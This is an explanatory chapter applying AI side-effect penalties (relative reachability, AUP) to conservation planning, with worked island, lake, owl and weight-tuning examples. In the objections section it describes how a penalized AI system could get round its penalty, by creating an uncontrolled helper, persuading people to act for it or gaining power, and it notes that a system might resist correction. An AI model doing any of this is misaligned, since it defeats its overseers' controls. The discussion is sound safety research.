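Relative reachability and AUP were first proposed on intuition, without a proof that either solved a particular problem. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, described the problem they thought these methods were addressing. In that problem, a system starts with only a probability for each possible reward function. At some later time $t$, the designer gives it the true reward function $R$, which it pursues from then on.

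They proved that, until then, the system should choose the policy that maximizes the following sum (written here without a constant factor):

$$E\left[\sum_{i=0}^{t-1} \gamma^i\, \bar{R}(s_i)\right] + E\left[\gamma^t\, E_R\left[V^*_R(s_t)\right]\right]$$

$\bar{R}$ is the average of the possible reward functions, and $V^*_R(s_t)$ is the most reward the system could collect from state $s_t$ onward if $R$ were the true one. The system should therefore balance the reward it expects now against its ability to serve many possible goals later. This follows because the system can't tell the possible goals apart before time $t$, so only their average matters. After time $t$ it collects as much reward as it can under the true goal, and that amount depends on the state it has reached.

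This is almost the same calculation as the one behind quasi-option value.

| Arrow and Fisher's planner | System that learns its goal later |
|---|---|
| Benefit in the first period, $B_1(d_1)$ | Expected reward before time $t$ |
| Unknown fact $\theta$, known from the second period | Unknown goal $R$, known from time $t$ |
| Value of choosing after learning, $E[\max\{B_2(0,\theta), B_2(1,\theta)\}]$ | Ability to serve many goals, $E_R[V^*_R(s_t)]$ |
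| Value of choosing without learning, $\max\{E[B_2(0,\theta)], E[B_2(1,\theta)]\}$ | No separate term |

Quasi-option value is the difference between the last two rows. The system's second term is the whole value of choosing after learning, so it includes both quasi-option value and the expected value of choosing without learning.

This model treats what people want as unknown, which makes it useful when the designer has left something out of the score. Suppose that moving the bird is certain to destroy the snail and that the bird will survive another year. Next year people will decide whether losing the snail counts as −3 or as nothing, and the two are equally likely. Moving the bird now is worth 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 on average. If the managers wait, they can move the bird if the snail's loss counts as nothing, which is worth 1, and leave it otherwise, which is worth 0, so waiting is worth 0.5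 on average. A system with a fixed score for the bird alone would move it at once, but one that treats its score as provisional would wait. This works only if the designer has assigned some probability to the snail mattering.

AUP differs from this result mainly in how it treats gains. Turner and colleagues rewrite the theorem to include a comparison with inaction, and in that version an increase in the ability to serve possible goals is a bonus. In the bird's last year, if the true goal is equally likely to be the bird's survival or the snail's, a harmless rescue scores 0.5 better on this term than waiting does. A destructive rescue scores the same as waiting, since it saves one possible goal and ruins the other. Absolute AUP penalizes both rescues, while decrease-only AUP penalizes the destructive one and gives the harmless one no bonus.

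Under the theorem, the goals should be the ones the designer might really have, weighted by how likely they are, whereas AUP can use random goals. The weight on future ability should be $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the chance at each step that the designer reveals the true goal. In AUP, the designer picks this weight.

One could defend AUP's absolute penalty by pointing out that the theorem assumes the designer's correction will arrive whatever the system does. Turner and colleagues warn that a real system trying to preserve its abilities might prevent people from correcting it. They also say they have not derived any existing method from the theorem, and that the choice between absolute and decrease-only penalties "remains more of an art than a science".

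Their experiments only partly support AUP. They let programs act in two of the gridworlds for ten steps, then scored how well each could pursue 1,000 randomly generated goals. AUP beat a program with no penalty on 78 percent of the goals in the crate room, but on only 49 percent in the room with the person. They also tried a version without the absolute value. This version penalizes gains in average ability and rewards losses, yet it behaved exactly like AUP, so these two rooms can't show whether penalizing losses matters.

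### Objections and replies

Lindner and colleagues object that impact measures don't distinguish good changes from bad ones. In their example, an AI system runs a chemical plant and receives a penalty for the mass of waste it releases, whether that waste is toxic or harmless, like oxygen. The system may choose a process that produces a small amount of mostly toxic waste over one that produces a lot of oxygen. Changing the penalty weight doesn't help, because the plant either shuts down or risks releasing the toxic waste. A penalty would also discourage welcome surprises, such as a free way to capture carbon dioxide.

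A decrease-only measure avoids part of this problem, since it doesn't penalize new possibilities. To address the rest, Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting some states more than others and learning the weights from people. Lindner and colleagues object that the designer would then have to specify values for every kind of side effect, which the penalty was meant to avoid. Naiff and Goel think the task is easier, because people may agree on how large a change is even if they disagree on whether it is good. This is plausible for the snail. Someone who cares only about individual conscious animals may not mind losing the species, but would probably accept that its extinction is a large and permanent change.

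A more general argument for impact penalties is weaker in conservation. Amodei and colleagues reasoned that the world is already fairly good by people's standards, so a random change is more likely to be very bad than very good. That assumption is sensible for a tidy house but much less convincing for an island where a species is dying out.

The results also depend on how the designer describes the world. If the description includes only whether the bird is alive, and not which islands it lives on, the island has four states instead of eight. The absolute version of relative reachability then gives both rescues the same penalty, 2/4, instead of 6/8 and 4/8. Each possible location for the bird that the designer adds to the description increases the penalty for a harmless rescue relative to a destructive one.

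AUP similarly depends on the chosen goals. If the only auxiliary goal is to keep the bird alive, absolute AUP gives both rescues a penalty of 1 in the last year, regardless of what happens to the snail. The designer doesn't always need to choose goals carefully, since five random ones were enough in Turner and colleagues' crate test. They explain that the abilities to achieve different goals tend to rise and fall together, so an action that ruins one will usually damage others. In the island example, however, random goals don't work with an absolute penalty. If each of the eight states has a random reward between 0 and 1, and managers can keep the islands in the best state they can reach, the average penalty is 0.22 for a harmless rescue and 0.20 for a destructive one, so the order is wrong again. Counting only losses corrects the order, with penalties of 0 for the harmless rescue and 0.03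 for the destructive one.

Naiff and Goel describe an argument by the researcher Stuart Armstrong that a system penalized for increasing its own abilities can avoid the penalty by creating a helper it doesn't control, because the helper's abilities don't count as its own. The system could also persuade a person to act for it, which is a particular concern with an adviser, since people carry out everything it recommends. Creating a helper doesn't get around a penalty for lost abilities, but a system can get around that penalty by becoming more powerful. If it can restore almost anything, it can make very large changes without losing any options. For example, if a zoo had a breeding colony of the snail, a system could recommend a plan that wiped out the wild population and receive no penalty, as long as managers could reintroduce the species later.

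One reply is to measure the world instead of what the system can do in it. Naiff and Goel describe a proposal by Armstrong and Levinstein to track billions of features, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, and penalize departures from their expected values, no matter who caused them. For conservation, the features could include the size of each wild population, which would also close the zoo loophole. But the penalty would also apply to changes that managers can easily undo, so it would no longer measure lost options.

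The number of states also limits the choice. A planner for 583 species, like the one for New Zealand's marine reserves, would have more than 10<sup>175</sup> possible states even if it recorded only whether each species was present. Exact relative reachability compares all pairs of states, so it would be infeasible. AUP would need only 583 auxiliary goals, one for the survival of each species. With a decrease-only penalty, it would measure the share of species that an action had made impossible to save, regardless of how finely the designer described their locations. This looks like the most suitable measure for a conservation adviser, although it would protect the snail only if someone had included it in the list of species. The disappointing SafeLife results with only four and eight goals also leave it unclear whether a system could learn hundreds of them well enough.

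## Find out what can be reversed in an ecosystem

Every penalty described so far depends on which changes the system's model treats as reversible. Changes were simple to classify on the island, where only extinction was permanent, but most changes to an ecosystem are harder. A polluted lake may clear in a year, in a century or never, and managers could clear some lakes only at a price nobody would pay.

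### Four meanings of "reversible"

Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2024), in *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, reviewed 91 papers that used these concepts substantively and found that 74.7 percent never defined them. Some researchers call a change irreversible if nothing can undo it, as with extinction, while others call it irreversible if it will outlast the period people care about. Manson (2007), in *The Concept of Irreversibility*, separates thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of the word and considers whether each is purely descriptive or partly a value judgment. A designer who wants an impact penalty to measure the size of a change, without judging whether the change is good, needs a purely descriptive sense.

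Verbruggen (2013), in *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making*, treats reversibility as a matter of degree that depends on how long the effects last, what it costs to revoke them, and whether something else could replace what was lost. Pols and Romijn (2013), in *Irreversible Social Change*, add that a change is always irreversible *for* someone. For example, the government can repeal a new law, but a citizen can't. They also object that Verbruggen's definition, which concerns how well a system functions, can miss things that people value for their own sake. If the Javan rhinoceros died out, another large herbivore might fill its place in the ecosystem, but people who value the rhinoceros would still have lost it.

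The designer therefore has to find out whether the earlier state can return, how long that would take, what it would cost and who could bring it about. Reachability measures whether the state can return, and discounted reachability also accounts for the time it would take. Neither includes cost, and both assume that the system or its users can carry out every action in the model. If those actions include buying every farm around a lake, the lake's pollution will count as reversible even if the conservation agency could never afford the farms.

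### The same pollution in three lakes

Phosphorus from fertilizer and sewage feeds algae, which cloud the water of a shallow lake. Plants on the bottom then die for lack of light, and the water fleas that eat algae disappear with them. This helps the lake stay cloudy even after the pollution falls. Carpenter, Ludwig and Brock (1999), in *Management of Eutrophication for Lakes Subject to Potentially Irreversible Change*, sorted polluted lakes into three types by how they respond to a cut in phosphorus input alone. A *reversible* lake recovers at once, in proportion to the reduction. A *hysteretic* lake recovers only after an extreme reduction that lasts for some time, and an *irreversible* lake doesn't recover.

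A single equation produces all three types. In the simplified form that Mäler, Xepapadeas and de Zeeuw (2000) use in *The Economics of Shallow Lakes*, it is

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = a - bx + \frac{x^2}{x^2 + 1}$$

Here $x$ is the amount of phosphorus in the algae, $a$ is the input from outside, and $bx$ is the amount lost as phosphorus sinks or flows away. The last term is the phosphorus that the lake recycles from its sediments. This recycling is close to zero in a clear lake, rises steeply as the lake becomes polluted and then levels off. Mäler and colleagues rescaled every quantity, so the equation has no units.

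The type of lake depends on the loss rate $b$. If $b$ is at least $3\sqrt{3}/8$, or about 0.65, losses outpace recycling enough to make the lake reversible. Between 0.5 and 0.65 the lake is hysteretic, and at 0.5 or below it is irreversible. When $b$ is 0.6, a clear lake turns cloudy once the input passes 0.102, and it clears again only after the input falls below about 0.09. Mäler and colleagues calculate that if the people around such a lake value clean water highly enough, the best constant input for them is 0.1, only 2 percent below the point where the lake would turn cloudy.

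Suppose a system advises three communities, each beside a clear lake with an input of 0.05. The system recommends more farming, which raises the input to 0.08 and holds it there until each lake settles. People then decide they want the old lake back. The table gives the results of solving the equation for each lake. The penalty is the loss in reachability of the lake's original state, before multiplying by β.

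| | Reversible lake (*b* = 0.7) | Hysteretic lake (*b* = 0.52) | Irreversible lake (*b* = 0.48) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phosphorus at the start | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| After the input rises to 0.08 | 0.14 | 1.47 | 1.73 |
| After the input returns to 0.05 | 0.08 | 1.31 | 1.60 |
| Time to recover with no input at all | 1 | 36 | Never |
| Penalty with no discount for time | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Penalty with a discount of 0.99 per unit of time | 0.01 | 0.30 | 1 |

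The same recommendation therefore gets almost no penalty at one lake and the maximum at another. The designer also has to consider cost and who has the power to act. The hysteretic lake's penalty, for example, is 0.30 only if somebody can stop all or nearly all of the phosphorus. If managers can only reduce the input to 0.03, the lake stays cloudy forever and the penalty is 1.

The irreversible lake is irreversible only if managers can do nothing except reduce the input. Mäler and colleagues mention that releasing a certain type of fish can change $b$. If this raised $b$ from 0.48 to above 0.5, stopping the input would clear the lake. The penalty therefore also depends on whether the designer includes releasing these fish among the possible actions.

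Managers often won't know which type of lake they have. Estimates of the model's parameters vary considerably from lake to lake, and *Critical phosphorus loading of different types of shallow lakes* finds that larger and deeper lakes turn cloudy at lower inputs. An input that was safe ten years ago may also no longer be safe. In simulations in *Ecological and Social Dynamics in Simple Models of Ecosystem Management* (Carpenter, Brock and Hanson, 1999), phosphorus slowly builds up in the sediment until one large input sets off an outbreak of pollution.

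One response is to average over the possibilities. If the three lakes in the table are equally likely, the average penalty with the discount is 0.44, and about three-quarters of it comes from the chance that the lake is irreversible. Carpenter, Ludwig and Brock reached a similar conclusion by calculating the inputs that maximize the combined economic benefits of farming and clean water. These inputs were usually lower when they allowed for random weather, policy delays and uncertain parameters. Managers may also get some warning. *Dynamics and Economics of Shallow Lakes* (2021), a survey of this research, describes simulations in which phosphorus levels fluctuate more before a lake turns cloudy.

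Real lakes can be as hard to restore as the model suggests. In a case summary for the Resilience Alliance, Meyers describes a lake where a new treatment plant cut phosphorus from outside by 80 percent in 1973. By 1981 the oxygen-starved conditions had still not reversed, because the sediments kept releasing phosphorus.

### How often damaged ecosystems recover

A designer who doesn't have a model of a particular ecosystem could start from how other ecosystems have recovered. *Restoration and repair of Earth's damaged ecosystems* (Jones et al., 2018) combined 400 studies containing 5,142 measurements of recovery after large disturbances such as logging, mining and oil spills. Ecosystems improved in every category, at a median rate of 2.9 percent a year, but rarely recovered completely. They came closest to full recovery after logging and remained furthest from it after nutrient pollution.

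Most of these ecosystems would recover within decades at a constant rate, but recovery slowed over time, and those that had been recovering for longer were no closer to complete recovery. Jones and colleagues suggest that the hardest species and interactions to restore may come back last, if at all. Half of their data covered ten years or less, so we can't tell from it whether full recovery would take a century or never happen.

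Active restoration, such as replanting, did not produce faster or more complete recovery than ending the damage alone. The evidence for this is weak, because only 16 of the studies compared the two in the same place, and managers may choose active restoration for the worst sites. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a "restore" action in the model brings back the original ecosystem. Under that assumption, the system would receive too small a penalty for destroying a wetland that managers planned to replace.

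Even ecosystems that recover have fewer organisms and less diversity in the meantime. *Anthropogenic ecosystem disturbance and the recovery debt* (Moreno-Mateos, Barbier and colleagues, 2017) measured this shortfall using data from 3,035 plots in 348 studies. In an average year, recovering ecosystems had 46 to 51 percent fewer organisms and 27 to 33 percent less diversity than undamaged ones. The abundance figures cover an average of 22 years, so the shortfall adds up to about 11 years' worth of an undamaged ecosystem's plants and animals.

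Reachability without a discount doesn't count this debt. A discount for time counts the delay but not how poor the ecosystem is while it recovers. Two forests that each take 50 years to recover get the same penalty, even if one keeps most of its animals throughout and the other is bare for decades. The designer would need a separate term for the shortfall during recovery. Both studies are also dated, since the researchers finished their main literature searches in May 2013. The studies share some data, so they don't provide two independent estimates.

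For managed relocation, the most important question is whether managers can remove a species once it has established itself. On islands, they often can. *The global contribution of invasive vertebrate eradication as a key island restoration tool* (Spatz, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) reports 1,550 attempts to eradicate invasive vertebrates on 998 islands, of which 88 percent succeeded. Managers probably attempt eradication mainly where they expect it to work, so the rate would be lower for an invader chosen at random. The island rate is an even poorer guide to species in connected rivers, such as Asian carp.

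Success in these figures means the invader is gone. On the refuge island, an 88 percent chance of removing the bird would not help the snails if the bird had already eaten the last of them.

### Reversibility classes for software

Researchers working on AI agents face a similar classification problem. *Can You Undo It?*, published in November 2026, includes a registry that sorts agents' actions into five classes.

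| Class | Meaning |
|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The action changes nothing outside the agent. |
| R1, restorable | The agent has a record of the earlier state, can put it back without help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. |
| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a limited cost. |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort. |
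| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall the effect or compensate for it. |

The distinction between R1 and R2 separates restoration from compensation. In one test, an agent created a database table and then deleted it, but in some cases an empty internal table remained, so the result was good enough for most purposes but was not the original state. *Revisable by Design* treats compensation as a burden that no planning can avoid once the agent has acted.

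Conservation also needs to distinguish compensation from restoration. A developer who clears grassland and protects other grassland has compensated for the damage without restoring anything. Pols and Romijn similarly separate compensation from substitution. In their example, a loaf of bread may compensate someone for losing a glass of water, but it can't replace the water if they are thirsty. If a designer counted every biodiversity offset as restoration, clearing land would look fully reversible.

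Undoing an action can also do harm if other things have changed since. *Can You Undo It?* tested this with text files that an agent had edited and a second writer had then changed. Restoring the whole file to its earlier state erased the second writer's work in all eight cases. A method that compared the versions to remove only the agent's edit preserved the later work in the four cases where the two edits were in different paragraphs. When the edits overlapped, it made no change and left the decision to a person.

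The same can happen on an island. Suppose the bird turns out to be harmless and, 20 years after its release, has become the main animal spreading the seeds of a native tree. Managers could still remove the bird, but the tree might then decline, which would take the island further from its earlier state in that respect. In a model that included only the bird and the snail, the removal would count as a complete reversal.

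The labels in the software scheme have been hard to assign. The researchers drafted classes for 536 tools, and one of them then reviewed a sample of 150, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system had proposed. Of the 148 tools that received a rating, 75 (50.7 percent) kept their draft class, 67 were rated higher and six lower. The number of sampled tools labeled restorable was 31 in the draft and two in the review. The review wasn't independent and contained errors of its own, so the agreement rate doesn't measure the draft's accuracy. But the labels depend heavily on assumptions, and some of the differences came from assumptions about who could carry out the recovery and whether outsiders might have seen the change.

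Even a careful label can be wrong in another setting. When the researchers closed and reopened a browser tab with unsaved text in a simple text box, the text came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Similarly, one recommendation had different consequences in each of the three lakes. A conservation agency would therefore have to classify actions such as "add phosphorus" or "release a bird" separately for each place.

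Parts of the scheme would still be useful to a conservation agency. An action that nobody has classified counts as irreversible by default, which is a sensible rule for a species nobody has studied. An agent can also move some actions to a more reversible class by saving the earlier state first, but if the save fails, the stricter class applies. Similarly, the agency could survey the refuge and establish a captive colony of the snail before releasing the bird. If the snails failed to breed in captivity, the release would again count as irreversible.

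The classes are too coarse. R3 includes every change to physical state, so putting up a fence and turning a hysteretic lake cloudy would both be at least R3. Nearly everything a conservation manager does in the field would fall in the top two classes. The scoring rule in *POLAR* is similarly coarse. It gives a sequence of actions the score of its least reversible step, so a ten-year restoration plan with one permanent step would score the same as one made up entirely of permanent steps. These rules may work for deciding when software should stop and ask a person, but a penalty has to compare plans that all change something. For that, the designer needs estimates of recovery time, cost and the share of the loss that would remain.

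### The barred owl plan

A very large change can still be reversible. In August 2024 the US Fish and Wildlife Service adopted a plan that would allow trained shooters to kill up to about 450,000 barred owls over 30 years in Washington, Oregon and California. The barred owl is native to eastern North America and spread west during the twentieth century. It competes with the northern spotted owl, a threatened species that has declined steeply. In October 2025 the US Senate rejected a resolution that would have overturned the plan.

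There is good evidence that shooting barred owls helps spotted owls. Wiens, Dugger and colleagues (2021), in *Invader removal triggers competitive release in a threatened avian predator*, reported an experiment in which researchers removed 2,485 barred owls from parts of five study areas. Spotted owl populations then declined by 0.2 percent a year where barred owls had been removed, compared with 12.1 percent a year elsewhere.

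The plan would kill an average of 15,000 barred owls a year, which the Fish and Wildlife Service estimated to be less than half a percent of the North American population. The species would remain common in the east, and if the shooting stopped, barred owls from nearby forests would move back in. The cull's effect on the population is therefore easy to reverse, and managers have to keep shooting to maintain it.

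Pols and Romijn describe a case in which people can save the last antelopes only by killing the last tigers. It raises the same dilemma as the bird and the snail. The owls are different, because only the spotted owl is at risk of extinction. A penalty based on the share of species that an action makes impossible to save would be zero for the owl cull. That is an advantage, because the penalty wouldn't block a rescue merely for being drastic.

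But the penalty would also be zero for every individual death. If one plan could save the spotted owl by killing 45,000 barred owls and another by killing 450,000, the penalty would be the same for both. Unless the reward included the cost of the shooting or the number of deaths, nothing would lead the system to recommend the smaller cull.

Death is irreversible for the owls that are shot. Under Pols and Romijn's definition, an animal can suffer irreversible harm if one can say what it means for that animal to survive and flourish. *Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2010) describes two senses of the term that explain the disagreement. One concerns the value of keeping options open, and the cull closes very few options for the species. The other concerns losses that are distinctive or even unique, and someone who values individual animals could say that each owl's death is such a loss.

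A designer could add a penalty for each animal killed, but the baseline would again be a problem. Most of the barred owls alive today would be dead in 30 years without any cull, so a penalty that compared only which individuals were alive at that point would miss most of the deaths the plan causes. The designer would have to count each of those deaths when it happens, or estimate the years of life lost.

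The system's advice would then depend on the size of the penalty. If saving the spotted owl is worth 1 and requires the full cull, any penalty above 1/450,000 per barred owl makes the system recommend against the cull. Someone who cares only about species would set the penalty at zero, while someone who cares mainly about individual animals might set it high enough to block the cull, even though the spotted owls would then continue to decline.

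## Set the penalty's weight in a conservation planning tool

Like the penalty per barred owl, the weight β can reverse the system's advice, so the designer needs a sound way to choose it. They also need a planning tool that can calculate the penalty, which the most widely used one can't do.

### What the tools represent

The conservation planning tool Marxan looks for a set of sites that meets conservation targets at the lowest cost, where a target is typically to protect at least 10 percent of each species' range. Silvestro, Goria and colleagues (2022) point out in *Improving biodiversity protection through artificial intelligence* that Marxan and similar programs optimize a one-time plan. Planners can rerun them with new data, but the programs don't simulate what happens to a site after someone protects it or leaves it alone. In Marxan, doing nothing would mean adding no sites, and "reachable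 state" would have no meaning because the program has no later states. Calculating an impact penalty from a list of sites would be a misuse of the software, and according to the user manual (Marxan, 2021), misuse can lead to misleading advice.

Silvestro and colleagues built CAPTAIN, an earlier version of the planner that chose the New Zealand marine reserves. It simulates wildlife populations, human disturbance and climate, and protects areas step by step as conditions change. In 250 simulations where CAPTAIN and Marxan each protected one area per time step, CAPTAIN did better in 77 percent and reduced species losses by 18.5 percent on average.

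In CAPTAIN, doing nothing means protecting no new cells in that step, and the reachable states are those the remaining budget could still bring about. Protecting a cell uses some of that budget, so a decrease-only AUP penalty with one goal per species would mostly measure how much harder it had become to save other species with the rest. Quintero Ossa and colleagues note that steps in the New Zealand version have no fixed length in years, so a designer can't yet specify a recovery time, such as 50 years for a forest.

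In Yao's planner for Lake Malawi, doing nothing would mean converting no land. In its model, managers can restore a cleared forest just by converting the land back, so the reachability penalty for clearing an old forest would be zero without a discount for time.

Some newer systems include a language model. In *VORTEX* (2025), a language model adjusts the reward of a planner that sends up to 100 patrols per round to 400 areas of a simulated park. Doing nothing would mean sending no patrols. Each reachable state consists only of a label for every area, "secure" or "at risk", so the simulation doesn't record animals killed by poachers and has no permanent loss for a penalty to measure.

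A chatbot that answers managers' questions has no explicit score to subtract a penalty from, and developers steer it through training and written instructions. A designer could ask it for several plans, including one to do nothing, and have other programs score them all, as Overman and Bayati do with software agents. The penalty would depend on how much a plan's scores differ from those of the do-nothing plan. This defines "do nothing", but "reachable state" would be only another program's estimate of what managers could still do.

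The penalty also has to cover the tool's advice. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) consider exempting an AI system's message from the penalty so that the system can be useful, but warn that the message could still be very dangerous. A conservation planning tool affects the world almost entirely through its messages, so exempting them would remove most of the penalty's protection.

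None of these planners subtracts an impact penalty, and nobody seems to have published a conservation tool that does. The weights below therefore come from the island example, not from experience.

### The island's weights

In the bird's last year, with a baseline of inaction and a reward of 1 for a living bird, waiting scores 0. The system recommends a rescue if β times the deviation is less than 1. The deviations from the earlier comparison give these limits:

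| Deviation measure | Blocks the harmless rescue | Blocks the destructive rescue |
|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability, decrease-only | Never | Above β = 8 |
| Relative reachability, absolute | Above β = 1.33 | Above β = 2 |
| AUP, decrease-only | Never | Above β = 2 |
| AUP, absolute | Above β = 2 | Above β = 1 |

With the decrease-only measures, the tool gives the right advice at any weight above their limit. With absolute AUP, it does so only at weights between 1 and 2. No weight works for absolute relative reachability, and at weights between 1.33 and 2 the tool blocks the harmless rescue and allows the rescue that destroys the snail.

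Managers usually know only the probability *p* that the snail will die. The people in the example want to move the bird if *p* is below one third. For the tool to recommend this, β must be 24 for decrease-only relative reachability, 6 for decrease-only AUP and 1.5 for absolute AUP. With absolute relative reachability and a β of 1.6, the tool would recommend moving the bird only if the snail were more likely than not to die.

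A weight therefore has meaning only for a particular measure. The limit for decrease-only relative reachability falls from 8 to 4 with the four-state description of the island, which leaves out where the bird lives. With one AUP goal for each of 583 species, losing one species is a deviation of only 1/583, so β must exceed 583 to block a destructive rescue worth 1. The weight also depends on the units of the reward. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), which introduced AUP, shows that a designer who multiplies the reward by some number must multiply β by the same number to keep the behavior unchanged.

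### Why there may be no weight that works

The decrease-only measures never block the harmless rescue because its deviation is 0, but real rescues nearly always change something permanently. Suppose again that moving the bird permanently introduces a mite to the refuge, and that the mite is found nowhere else. If the designer adds the mite's presence on the refuge to the description, the islands have 16 states instead of eight. If the managers wait, the mite dies out with the bird and only two states remain reachable, both without the mite. Any rescue makes both unreachable, whether or not the snail survives.

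Relative reachability therefore gives both rescues a deviation of 2/16, so the penalty blocks both if β is above 8 and neither if β is below 8. The measure could distinguish them in earlier years, when the bird would survive without help. It can't in the last year, because the mite alone removes every option that waiting would have kept.

AUP works better for the mite. If the designer adds a third goal, keeping the refuge free of the mite, the decrease-only deviation is 1/3 when the snail survives and 2/3 when it doesn't, so any β between 1.5 and 3 separates the two rescues. But the range narrows with every lasting change that the goals cover. If a good rescue has deviation *h* and killing the snail adds *e*, the usable weights lie between 1/(*h* + *e*) and 1/*h*. With ten harmless but permanent changes, each adding as much deviation as killing the snail, the top of the range is only 10 percent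 above the bottom.

Differences in reward can leave no value of β that gets every decision right. If managers could also carry out a harmless rescue of a second species, worth half as much as the bird, absolute AUP would block that rescue at any β above 1 but allow the destructive rescue of the bird at any β below 1.

### Tuning on known answers

Researchers who test penalties in gridworlds know the right behavior in advance, so they can try several weights and keep the best. Lapeyrolerie and colleagues describe the usual way of tuning a planner as training it repeatedly with different settings and keeping those that earn the most reward. If that comparison leaves out the penalty, it would normally select a weight (β) of zero, since a penalty can only reduce the reward the system earns. A conservation designer therefore needs cases where people have already judged which advice was right.

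Another obvious procedure, which Armstrong and Levinstein discuss, is to start with a β so high that the system does nothing and lower it until the system does something useful. They warn that a designer might take a million steps while the system still does nothing, then jump over the safe range into the dangerous one on the next step. Lindner and colleagues make the same point about any fixed step size. There may also be no safe range.

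These warnings mainly concern powerful systems that act on their own. Managers can reject a bad plan from an advisory tool, but only if they recognize that it is bad. Naiff and Goel observe that a system may foresee long-term effects that people don't, which could lead the designer to misjudge which weights are safe. A reviewer who had never heard of the snail would see a plan that rescues the bird and conclude that β was low enough.

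### Trade-off curves

Conservation planners already tune one kind of penalty. Marxan can penalize the length of a reserve system's boundary, which favors a few compact reserves over many scattered ones. A weight called the boundary length modifier sets the size of this penalty. The *Calibrating trade-offs tutorial* for prioritizr, another planning program, describes how planners choose such weights. They generate plans with different settings, measure how well each plan does on every criterion, and pick the one with the best balance.

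This works for boundaries because planners can look at the plans on a map and decide how much extra cost they would accept for a more compact reserve. They could draw a similar curve for the island, with the chance of saving the bird on one axis and the options lost on the other. But someone would still have to decide what loss of options to accept for a better chance of saving the bird.

The function *calibrate_cohon_penalty* replaces that judgment with a formula. It takes the plan that does best on the main objective and the plan that does best on the penalized quantity, then divides the difference in their main objective values by the difference in their penalized quantities. The next example applies the formula to the island with decrease-only AUP, adding the option of a slower rescue that succeeds 80 percent of the time and has a 10 percent chance of killing the snail.

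| Plan | Expected reward | Deviation | Score at β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast rescue, snail certain to die | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Slow rescue | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.7 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The extremes are the fast rescue and waiting, so the formula gives 1/0.5 = 2. At that weight the system chooses the slow rescue, which is a sensible compromise. If the slow rescue weren't available, the formula would still give 2, but the two remaining plans would tie, leaving the managers without advice. The formula would also give 2 if people cared nothing about the snail or valued it a hundred times as much as the bird, because it uses only the range of available plans.

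### Adjusting the weight after losses

A designer could also let β change with experience. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, developed a rule for this and tested it in simulations of robot navigation, manufacturing and stock trading. In the notation used here, the rule is

$$\beta_{t+1} = \beta_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

The loss $\ell_t$ is 1 if the latest decision did harm and 0 otherwise. The designer chooses the acceptable rate of harm, $\alpha$, and the step size, $\eta$. β rises after a loss, which makes the system more cautious, and falls slightly after a decision without one. Overman and Bayati combined this rule with an AUP-style penalty for AI agents that repair software. With a target of 10 percent, their system accepted sabotaged code in 9.7 percent of 300 cases.

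The rule comes with a guarantee that needs no assumptions about how likely the various harms are. If $\beta_{safe}$ is a weight at which the system always does nothing, and doing nothing is harmless, the number of losses in $T$ decisions is at most

$$\alpha T + \frac{\beta_{safe} - \beta_0}{\eta} + 1$$

Over thousands of software repairs, the last two terms hardly matter. But if an agency makes one relocation decision a year for 20 years, with a target of 1 percent, a step size of 1, a starting weight of 0 and a safe weight of 8, the guarantee allows up to nine losses, each of which could be a species. A larger step or a higher starting weight would reduce that number, but the rule would still lower β after every decision without a loss.

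The guarantee is weaker still when harm appears late. Overman and Bayati prove that each step of delay in learning about losses can add one more loss to the limit. If an invasion took 35 years to become apparent, as the Japanese smelt's did in California, the agency could lose a species in each of its 20 decisions without breaking the guarantee. Overman and Bayati accept that their method is less suitable for extremely rare catastrophes.

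The assumption that doing nothing is harmless also fails in the bird's last year. If a lost bird counts as a loss, no value of β is safe. If only lost snails count, the rule raises β each time a rescue destroys a snail but never lowers it when a bird dies while managers wait. Over time, the rule would make the system act too rarely.

Lekeufack and colleagues also describe a version that sets the weight from past cases instead of adjusting it during use. To keep the expected loss at 1 percent or below, it needs at least 99 comparable cases, even if none of them ended in a loss. The designer must also know what would have happened in each case under other weights. An agency that has moved a dozen species to a dozen different places has neither enough comparable cases nor this knowledge.

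Simulations can supply thousands of cases, but these include only the harms someone has put into the simulator. Quintero Ossa and colleagues tried training their planner on the worst quarter of simulated outcomes, hoping it would learn to avoid disasters. They concluded that this didn't help, because each trained planner ended with the same result under all ten random patterns of disturbance they tested. Tuning β in that simulator would reveal little about disasters either.

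### A price or a limit

An impact penalty lowers the value of a damaging action, but a large enough reward can still outweigh it. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026), a paper about training AI systems to put people's welfare before their own reward, works out when a fixed penalty is enough to rule out forbidden actions. If the value of every action lies between −*M* and *M*, the penalty must be larger than 2*M*, the width of the range. If values can grow without limit, no fixed penalty is enough, and the designer has to remove the forbidden actions from the choices or rank them below every permitted one.

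A penalty large enough to outweigh any possible gain can make a planner extremely cautious about small gains. If a planner earns 1 for each of 583 living species, its reward ranges from 0 to 583, so the penalty for losing one species must be above 583. (If the deviation is the share of species lost, β must be above 340,000.) With that penalty, the planner would refuse to rescue one species if the rescue had more than a 1-in-583 chance of destroying another. Armstrong and Levinstein propose instead capping the reward at a level the system can approach without much difficulty.

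In 1952 the economist Siegfried von Ciriacy-Wantrup proposed a limit called the *safe minimum standard*, under which society keeps a living resource above the level where its decline would become impractical to reverse. In 1978 Richard Bishop argued that people should depart from the standard only if keeping it would impose unacceptable losses on society. With this exception, the limit works like a finite penalty, which a large enough loss can outweigh. On the island, the standard for the bird requires the rescue, but the standard for the snail forbids it unless losing the bird would be unacceptable.

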